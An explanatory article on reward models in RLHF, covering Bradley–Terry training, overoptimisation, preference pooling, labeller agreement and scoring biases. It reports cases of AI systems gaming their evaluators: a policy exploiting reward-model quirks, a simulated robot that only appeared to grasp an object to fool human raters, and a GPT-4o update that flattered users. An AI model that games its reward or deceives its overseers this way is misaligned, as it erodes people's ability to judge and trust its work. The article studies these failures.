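# Reward models as learned proxies for human judgement, and how their scores differ from task success

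## What is a reward model, and why has it been called a vibe check?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Developers of language models train it on pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred, until its scores predict those preferences. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was a large part of what made ChatGPT pleasant to use.

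Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and people can't read every answer a model produces during training, so a reward model scores the answers instead. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, and its usefulness depends on how closely it matches what people wanted. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that the match is rather loose and described the reward model as "just a vibe check", a quick overall impression of whether an answer seems good, without any test of whether it is.

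### How the training works

Training with a reward model starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned from trillions of fragments of text to predict what comes next. Such a model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

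Supervised fine-tuning corrects much of this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that became standard for several years. It used about 13,000 prompts for this step, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers and later compared the model's outputs.

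Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs to compare, and the team had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They built the reward model from a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the final layer, which produces words, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely a labeller is to prefer one answer to the other, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Because only differences count, the scale has no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

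The language model now becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy: a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. It writes an answer to one of about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person compares or marks the answers at this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

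r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the learned score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before this stage began. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 times β.

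In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores may be unreliable for answers unlike those in its training data.

Labellers preferred the answers of the largest model trained this way, InstructGPT, to those of the plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These figures measure labellers' approval, which is also what the reward model had learned to predict. The rate of invented facts in answers that should have drawn only on a supplied text is a measure nearer to task success. It fell from 41% to 21%, although labellers did the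 counting there too.

### Where the method came from

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between clips of behaviour one to two seconds long, and needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. The method was meant for tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot demonstrate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 such choices. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the broad range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. In Lambert's account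 of the field in 2026, much of the feedback now comes from AI systems, and human preferences are still used but are no longer the industry's main focus.

### Karpathy's argument from Go

Karpathy made the case in a post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the post's central passage on his website, and The Decoder retold the thought experiment behind Karpathy's argument in *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*.

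AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that overtook the best human Go players, improved by playing games and adjusting towards moves that won. Karpathy asked what would have happened if DeepMind had used RLHF instead. Labellers would have picked the board position they liked better from each pair they were shown. DeepMind would have trained a reward model on about 100,000 of these choices, and the program would then have learned to reach positions with high scores from that model.

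Karpathy expected little from such a program, for two reasons. First, the impressions could mislead, because a position may look strong to a labeller and still lose. Second, and in his view much worse, training would find positions that the network scores very highly by accident. The network has billions of parameters but has learned from a limited sample of positions. Outside that sample its scores are more or less arbitrary and some will be enormous, so a procedure that searches for high scores will find those.

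These two problems are independent. Accidental high scores could still occur if the judges of Go were perfect, and a network that copied its labellers exactly would reproduce their mistakes. Karpathy saw both problems in language models. During training, an assistant may start to answer many prompts with "the" repeated many times, because the reward model happens to rate that string as excellent. Developers can add the string to the training data as a bad answer, but then another odd answer turns up that the reward model overrates. They therefore stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, before overoptimisation, when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse.

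The Decoder slightly overstates the contrast with AlphaGo when it says the program learned "without human intervention". *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a program trained on human experts' games as well as through self-play. The later AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Karpathy's point still holds because it concerns the reward, which in self-play was the result of the game.

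Experiments in backgammon have tested part of this argument. By 1989, Gerald Tesauro had built something close to a reward model, described in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. The network compared two board positions by giving each a single score, and it learned to score positions from the moves an expert had chosen over the alternatives. Tesauro's later paper, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared networks trained this way with networks of the same design that had learned only from the outcomes of games against themselves. The best preference network won 59.4% of its games against a commercial program, and the best outcome network won 66.2%. In 10,000 games between the two, the outcome network won 55% to 45%.

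That result fits the worry about misleading impressions, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of copying errors. Tesauro estimated that human experts would win about 75% of games against the same commercial program, more than either network, so at least part of the preference network's shortfall must have come from imperfect copying. He suggested that a network that imitates experts gets into complicated positions that the experts can handle and it cannot. The experiment also doesn't test for accidental high scores, because nobody trained a new player to maximize the preference network's score.

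*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a clearer case of expert taste going wrong. For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a single checker to an exposed point, a gamble known as slotting. TD-Gammon, a program that learned from the outcomes of its own games, rated a safer move higher after playing out both choices many times. A few top players tried the safer move and had notable success with it in tournaments, and slotting almost disappeared. Because the experts had nearly all agreed, training a network on more of their comparisons would only have taught it the same mistake with greater confidence.

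### Why choosing helps all the same

Karpathy still counted RLHF as a net benefit. The favourite reason in the post is that people find it much easier to choose a good answer than to write one. Ask an average labeller for a poem about paperclips and the result will probably be poor, but the same labeller can pick a decent poem out of several. Imitation gives the model only what people can write. Comparison also draws on what they can recognise. (Karpathy mentioned a further benefit: a reward model strong enough to notice invented facts can mark them down, which teaches the policy to avoid guessing.)

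The summarisation experiment supports this. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the advantage of training on comparisons came from longer summaries, but when Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, labellers still preferred those of their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human ones about 65% of the time. OpenAI found something similar with the backflip. Less than an hour of a person's choices produced a more elegant jump than a reward that took two hours to write by hand. Tesauro had already given a reason to prefer comparisons to marks out of ten. Experts in many fields do not think in absolute scores and would find it unnatural to give them.

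Training a reward model on human choices depends on people being able to see which output is better. A reader can judge a short poem by reading it, but two translations of the same program may look equally tidy when only one of them runs. Choosing between them properly takes nearly as much work as writing one.

Karpathy named four requests for which an objective reward is hard to find: summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about pip (the tool that installs Python packages), telling a joke, and rewriting Java code as Python. What a summary should keep depends on who will read it and why. The right answer to the pip question depends on facts about the asker's computer that the question leaves out. The audience's reaction is most of what someone telling a joke wants, so a human verdict is close to the goal itself, provided that the labeller shares the audience's sense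 of humour. The Java rewrite has the most definite standard, because one can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Karpathy thought the problem difficult but not impossible in principle, and wrote that nobody had yet convincingly done full reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Since then, developers have trained models heavily on verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as running a program's tests, so the code example looks easier than it did in 2024.

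### Three quantities and two gaps

Telling misleading impressions apart from accidental high scores requires distinguishing the true objective, human judgement and the learned score. The true objective is what one wants from an answer, such as a program that works or a summary that is accurate and useful. Human judgement is a person's verdict on the answer, usually made with limited time and information. The learned score is the reward model's output. It can differ from human judgement, as with an accidental high score, and human judgement can differ from the true objective, as when an answer gives a misleading impression.

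Technical surveys tend to combine the gap between the true objective and human judgement with the gap between that judgement and the reward model's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts a true but unobserved utility with the learned reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) contrasts a true objective with a proxy, and treats the proxy as misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from the true objective. The same ranking test works for each gap separately. If a labeller prefers the worse of two answers, their judgement differs from the true objective. If the reward model ranks the pair differently from the labeller, its score differs from their judgement. When both happen, the errors cancel and the reward model favours the better answer, so disagreeing with a labeller does not prove that the reward model is wrong.

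For example, a shopkeeper might ask for a line of Python that averages the day's sales, and a model might answer with `sum(sales) / len(sales)` and a sentence of explanation. A labeller finds the answer clear and approves it. But the shop is closed on Sundays, so the list of sales is empty that day and the program crashes when it tries to divide by zero. If the reward model gave the answer a high score, it predicted the labeller's judgement correctly, and the failure lies entirely in the gap between human judgement and the true objective.

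Suppose instead that the shop opens every day and always sells something. The same line now works, and the labeller is right to approve of it. But the reward model gives it a low score, perhaps because it learned from labellers who usually picked longer answers. Here the reward model has failed to match the labeller's correct judgement.

A reward model's scores can match human judgement fairly closely on ordinary answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. However, the test used ordinary answers, and Karpathy was concerned about the peculiar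 ones that training produces. New comparisons can help with those. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting them while the agent trained, and found that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Karpathy was less hopeful about language models, where each correction seemed to leave other weaknesses that training could exploit.

Collecting more comparisons does much less to close the gap between human judgement and the true objective, because the people judging have the same limitations as before. For example, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

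For text, the remedies have more to do with how labellers work than with correcting a camera angle. Stiennon and colleagues reported that labellers in an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were fairly poor. In response, they gave their own labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

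Instructions to labellers can also pull their judgements away from what users want. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to do the same. Most comparisons were also judged by just one contractor each, who had not written the prompt and could not see what the answer was for. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since that was what the team really cared about.

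## What does a reward model recover from pairwise comparisons?

Training on pairwise comparisons produces scores that capture how often people pick one answer over another to the same prompt. This is narrower than a measure of quality, since each comparison records which answer a person chose but not how much better they thought it was. Whether a single scale can capture even how often people pick each answer depends on how consistent the choices are and, when many people have made them, on how those people differ.

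### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. For a prompt x, it gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A's lead grows. Turned round, the formula makes the lead equal to the logarithm of the odds. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the odds are three to one and the fitted scores differ by ln 3, about 1.10.

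Training finds these differences by minimising a loss. For a comparison in which a person chose y⁺ and rejected y⁻, the loss is

−ln P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻)

which is small if the model gave the actual choice a high probability. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 75 choose A. With equal scores the average loss is 0.69. A lead of 1.10 for A brings it down to 0.56, the lowest it can go. A lead of 3 pushes it up to 0.80, because the model would then put the chance of choosing A at 95% and the 25 choices of B would count heavily against it.

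The formula also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two score leads add up to 2.20. That corresponds to odds of nine to one, so the formula predicts that 90% will prefer A to C, though the actual share may differ.

The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes none of them. Labellers never compare a poem with an answer about income tax, so their choices don't determine how the two should score relative to each other, and a 4 for the poem and a 2 for the tax answer do not mean that the poem is better. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that the shift doesn't affect the policy either. Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x,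 y)/β). Adding a constant to the scores multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on new pairs and by the behaviour it produces, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute amount of value.

### What the comparisons encode

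In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the comparison data. In most other analyses of reward models, true scores are assumed to exist and the question is how quickly training finds them. For each prompt and each pair of answers, A and B, the data give the share of comparisons that A won. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar call the full set of these shares the conditional preference distribution. It exists regardless of how the labellers made their choices, and it is what a reward model has to predict.

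One score per answer can reproduce all the shares only if each answer can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B are always h(A)/h(B). The score is then the logarithm of h. Under this same restriction, two 75% preferences implied a 90% one.

Pukdee and colleagues showed that the structure appears automatically if winning and losing answers are drawn independently. Imagine a developer who builds comparisons from two generators, one for good answers and one for bad, and draws from each without regard to the other. The right score is then

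r(x, y) = ln [ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ]

where p₊ is the probability of drawing the answer as a winner and p₋ the probability of drawing it as a loser. If an answer makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers, its score is ln 3. An answer that makes up 3% of each scores zero. The first beats the second in 75% of their meetings, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires.

In ordinary labelling, the winner and the loser aren't generated independently, because a single choice decides both. But whenever one score fits people's preferences, some pair of independent generators would encode the same preferences, so a high score can still be read as meaning that an answer is more typical of winners than of losers. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for data in which someone made the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two answers are then closely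 dependent.

Even when no set of scores can match the preferences exactly, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry fit. This is because the loss is, apart from a constant, the average KL divergence between each pair's actual and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often the pair appears. Pukdee and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 items. They altered a set of preferences so that no scores could match them, while keeping the closest fit the same. With 128 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points on the original preferences and 10.2 on the altered ones. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, but more data couldn't remove the mismatch between that target and the altered preferences.

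The fit also depends on which answers labellers compare. If they compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, their choices don't determine how the two pairs score relative to each other. A neural network fills this gap by generalising from other examples. Pukdee and colleagues measured how well a dataset's comparisons cover the ones that matter in a test, a property they call connectivity. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general requests. Training on SHP, which has high connectivity to the test, gave 78.4% accuracy, while training on HH-RLHF, which has more comparisons about safety, gave 74.0%. The best result, 82.2%, came from training on data from the same source as the test. Another reward model labelled the test data, so these figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

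### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Any scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C, which contradicts the third result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that, in general, no single score can perfectly capture preferences that form a cycle.

Suppose A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B, B wins two thirds of its comparisons with C, and C wins two thirds of its comparisons with A. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Each answer here has an average win rate of one half, which is what equal scores predict, so the best fit scores all three equally. It would do the same if people had no preference among the answers, so nobody could tell from the scores which situation produced them.

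Now suppose that labellers never compare C with A. The best fit scores A above B by ln 2 and B above C by ln 2, which matches both sets of choices perfectly. But it also predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%, so a reward model can fit its training pairs well and still be wrong about a pair that labellers never compared.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) made this point but left open whether individuals have cyclic preferences, a question researchers have debated for decades. An individual's choices could form a cycle if different qualities decided different comparisons, such as accuracy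 in one and clarity in the next. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built test data this way, using answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

Deliberately built cycles don't show how common natural ones are. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates for LLM judges, language models prompted to compare answers. When they compared long answers to questions, GPT-4o's verdicts formed cycles in 4.7% of the cases that could be tested, and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. The rate for human judges could be higher or lower.

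One way to keep the information is to train a network that takes in both answers and predicts which one wins, without scoring each separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* then looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the symmetrical cycle, without a KL penalty, that policy would give A, B and C a third of the time each.

### Pooling people who want different things

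A 75% preference for A over B could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses a little erratically, or that three quarters of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The fitted difference in reward is 1.10 in both cases, because the reward model's training data doesn't include who made each choice or how much they cared.

A reward model can give a higher score to the answer that people value less on average. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 6 and answer B at 5, while the other 40% value A at 2 and B at 7. If everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. But A's average value is 4.4 and B's is 5.8. If the minority had preferred B by only half a point, the choices would have been the same but A would have had the higher average, so more comparisons can't distinguish the two cases.

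Random errors in people's choices reveal a little about how strongly they feel, because people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with these values as their own scores, the majority chooses A only 73% of the time, while the minority chooses B over 99% of the time. B then wins 56% of comparisons overall. But this effect weakens quickly as the majority's preference gets stronger. If the majority preferred A by two points, A would win 53% of comparisons even though B would still have the higher average value.

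*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses how training in general handles differences that its data doesn't record. The paper calls these differences hidden context, which includes a labeller's identity, circumstances or idea of the task. In one hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on the customers' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives the others of information they badly need.

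Their main result is that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the other candidate answers. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof from the condition used earlier for the cycle, which is that an answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one at the best fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores and the actual rates put the answers in the same order.

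A Borda count can rank one answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, B averages 1.4 points and A averages 1.2, so B ranks first even though 60% of people prefer A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
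| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins a majority against both B and C, but B gets the highest score because it has the highest average. The fitted model would predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting that reward models inherit. If C is removed, A scores higher than B, because the only comparison left is the one A wins with 60%. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Under that rule, A would come first.

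Whether C is included, and how many times, has nothing to do with the merits of A and B. A language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. If C appeared in three wordings instead of one, B's average would rise from 70% to 85% and A's would stay at 60%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

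A real reward model also uses one set of parameters for every prompt and answer, so it can't adjust each score freely. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can score the answer everybody prefers below the alternative. This happens when the weights that suit the other comparisons put this pair in the wrong order. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur.

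The harm from pooling depends on the kind of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores still rank answers by average value if hidden differences spread the value of every answer in the same way, as simple random error would. The ranking can go wrong for answers like the Pell Grant advice, which matter far more to some people than to others. A Borda count gives less weight to extreme values, which hurts the low-income students but could also stop a small group with extreme views from dominating. It also tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which matters a lot when the answers are jokes.

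Hidden differences in judgement can come from the instructions as well as the labellers. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, labellers judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The researchers also trained a version that gives each answer a range of possible scores, where a wide range indicates that the two standards conflict. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

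### How often people agree

Labellers of general preference data usually agree with one another between 60% and 80% of the time, although the studies counted agreement differently. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found agreement of about 73% among the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on a sample of 300 comparisons. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), three people judged 400 pairs and agreed about 60% of the time, but they could also declare a tie, so random answers would have agreed only 33% of the time.

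Agreement depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. Some disagreement evidently arises because one reader notices something that another misses.

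How often people agree with each other also limits how well any reward model can predict an individual's choice. If two people chosen at random agree on 73% of pairs, a model that always picked the more popular answer would match a random person's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher figure applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

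*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagree, using two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. Excluding disagreements where nobody felt strongly, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the answers contributed to some of these disagreements, but most involved vague prompts, refusals or matters of style such as length. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and the two answers interpreted it in different but reasonable ways. One described itself in the character of a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

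A well-fitted reward model should give similar scores to two answers that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between reward models' scores was about as large on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every individual vote. They also tested Skywork-Reward, a widely used model, on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On average, it gave the higher-scoring answer a 76% probability of being preferred, compared with 84% where annotators agreed on a winner. The Borda result assumes a model trained on enough votes per pair to learn how they split. In practice, the model has to predict from other prompts which questions will divide people, and it does this badly.

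People also don't always agree with their own earlier judgements. In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) on how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They kept their preference in 73.9% of cases where they had first rated an answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had rated it slightly better. The sample is small, and questions about personal memory may be unusually hard to judge, but much of the apparent disagreement between people could come from each person's own inconsistency.

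### Is there a true reward behind the choices?

Much of the theory of RLHF assumes that every answer has a true numerical value and that people's choices are imperfect readings of it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out a model in which each answer to a prompt has a fixed value, and each annotator sees that value with a personal bias and picks the answer that looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the model gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. In this model, when 25% of people choose B over A, their biases have outweighed A's real advantage.

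Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that the true value is more than a convenient fiction, because if people only ever compare answers, it is unclear that any meaningful number exists beyond the order of the answers. They would measure a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats one from a reference model. This measure needs no unit of value. It also suits best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because doubling every score doesn't change which answer is kept.

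Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the order itself may be unstable. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not really hold, or formed them on the spot under the influence of the wording. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating a question won't reveal that annotators interpret it differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who always takes it to mean comforting will both be consistent, even though they are measuring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences, and that if a person picks A in 75% of contexts, it is often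 reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They object to treating every label this way, including those from people with no view.

The practical case for the Bradley–Terry model doesn't depend on a true reward existing. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation, in which the score stands for whatever the annotators were responding to in the answers they saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also calls it a useful approximation that often works well. The closest-fit result of Pukdee and colleagues supports treating the model as an approximation, since training has a definite target even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. *Mind the Gap* adds guarantees for learned scores that still hold when the assumption is wrong, with an extra term for the size of the misfit.

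The approximation is probably good enough for predicting which of two ordinary answers people will choose, and for that purpose it matters little whether a true reward exists. It matters more when a developer treats the scores as amounts of benefit to add up across people. Even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit would not justify that, because populations with quite different values can produce the same choices. However, Halpern and colleagues describe conditions under which two comparisons from each annotator, kept together, are enough to work out what types of people are in the population and how common each type is. Ordinary datasets lose that link because they pool the choices anonymously.

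## Which features of an answer earn a high score?

Labellers' choices correlate with easily measured features of an answer, such as its length, as well as ones that are harder to measure, such as whether it is true. A feature can earn a high score because people favour it, or because the reward model gives it more weight than they do, even if they give it none. Researchers use the word "bias" for both cases.

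### What people vote for

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. They tend to prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers told a language model to favour the longer answer, and its choices matched 57.1% of arena votes.

The arena's operators correct for such tastes by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model. For language models A and B,

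ln(odds that A beats B) = (s_A − s_B) + γ · (d_A − d_B)

Here s is a model's strength, d measures a feature of its answer such as length, and γ is the weight voters give that feature, estimated from the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, so its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If the extra length of A's answers accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

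When the operators applied this correction to length, headings, lists and bold text in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Of these features, length had the largest effect. The correction can also discount votes for long answers that won because they contained more useful information.

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an arena score that put it second, but the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. That version's answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emoji. The arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and when they added the released version, it ranked about thirty places lower. People rather than a reward model chose the winners in the arena, so the experimental version earned its votes through something that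 people favoured.

People also favour answers that agree with them and sound confident. In research that Lamparth and colleagues survey, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. Raters also marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, and they were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. The preference for agreement drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

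### What networks add or exaggerate

Some features that earn high scores have no obvious source in human taste. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of a leading reward model from the Skywork family. Researchers rewrote answers without changing their length, then compared the reward model's scores with an LLM judge's verdicts. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured ten that the judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

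Training the policy can also amplify a preference that the reward model has learned accurately. If labellers choose the longer answer 57% of the time, the policy does best by writing long answers whenever the gain in score outweighs the KL penalty, rather than 57% of the time. One study in the survey found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer answers in the preference data.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI were recent and performed well on public benchmarks. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on a network called DeBERTa.

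The length test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The language model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model succeeds if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, and it should succeed equally often with the short and long versions of the correct solution.

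| Reward model | Success with short correct solution | Success with long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% came from favoring longer solutions. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, but this overcorrected, and the models favored shorter ones. With the long version, the Allen model did only slightly better than chance.

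On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This measure is too crude to show the result above, because it pools answers to different prompts. Scores aren't comparable across prompts, and a good answer to a demanding prompt may need more words.

Hedging had a larger effect than length for most of the models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of questions. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a wrong answer with the same hedge above the blunt version only 0.7% of the time, although the hedge should help a wrong answer because it at least warns the reader.

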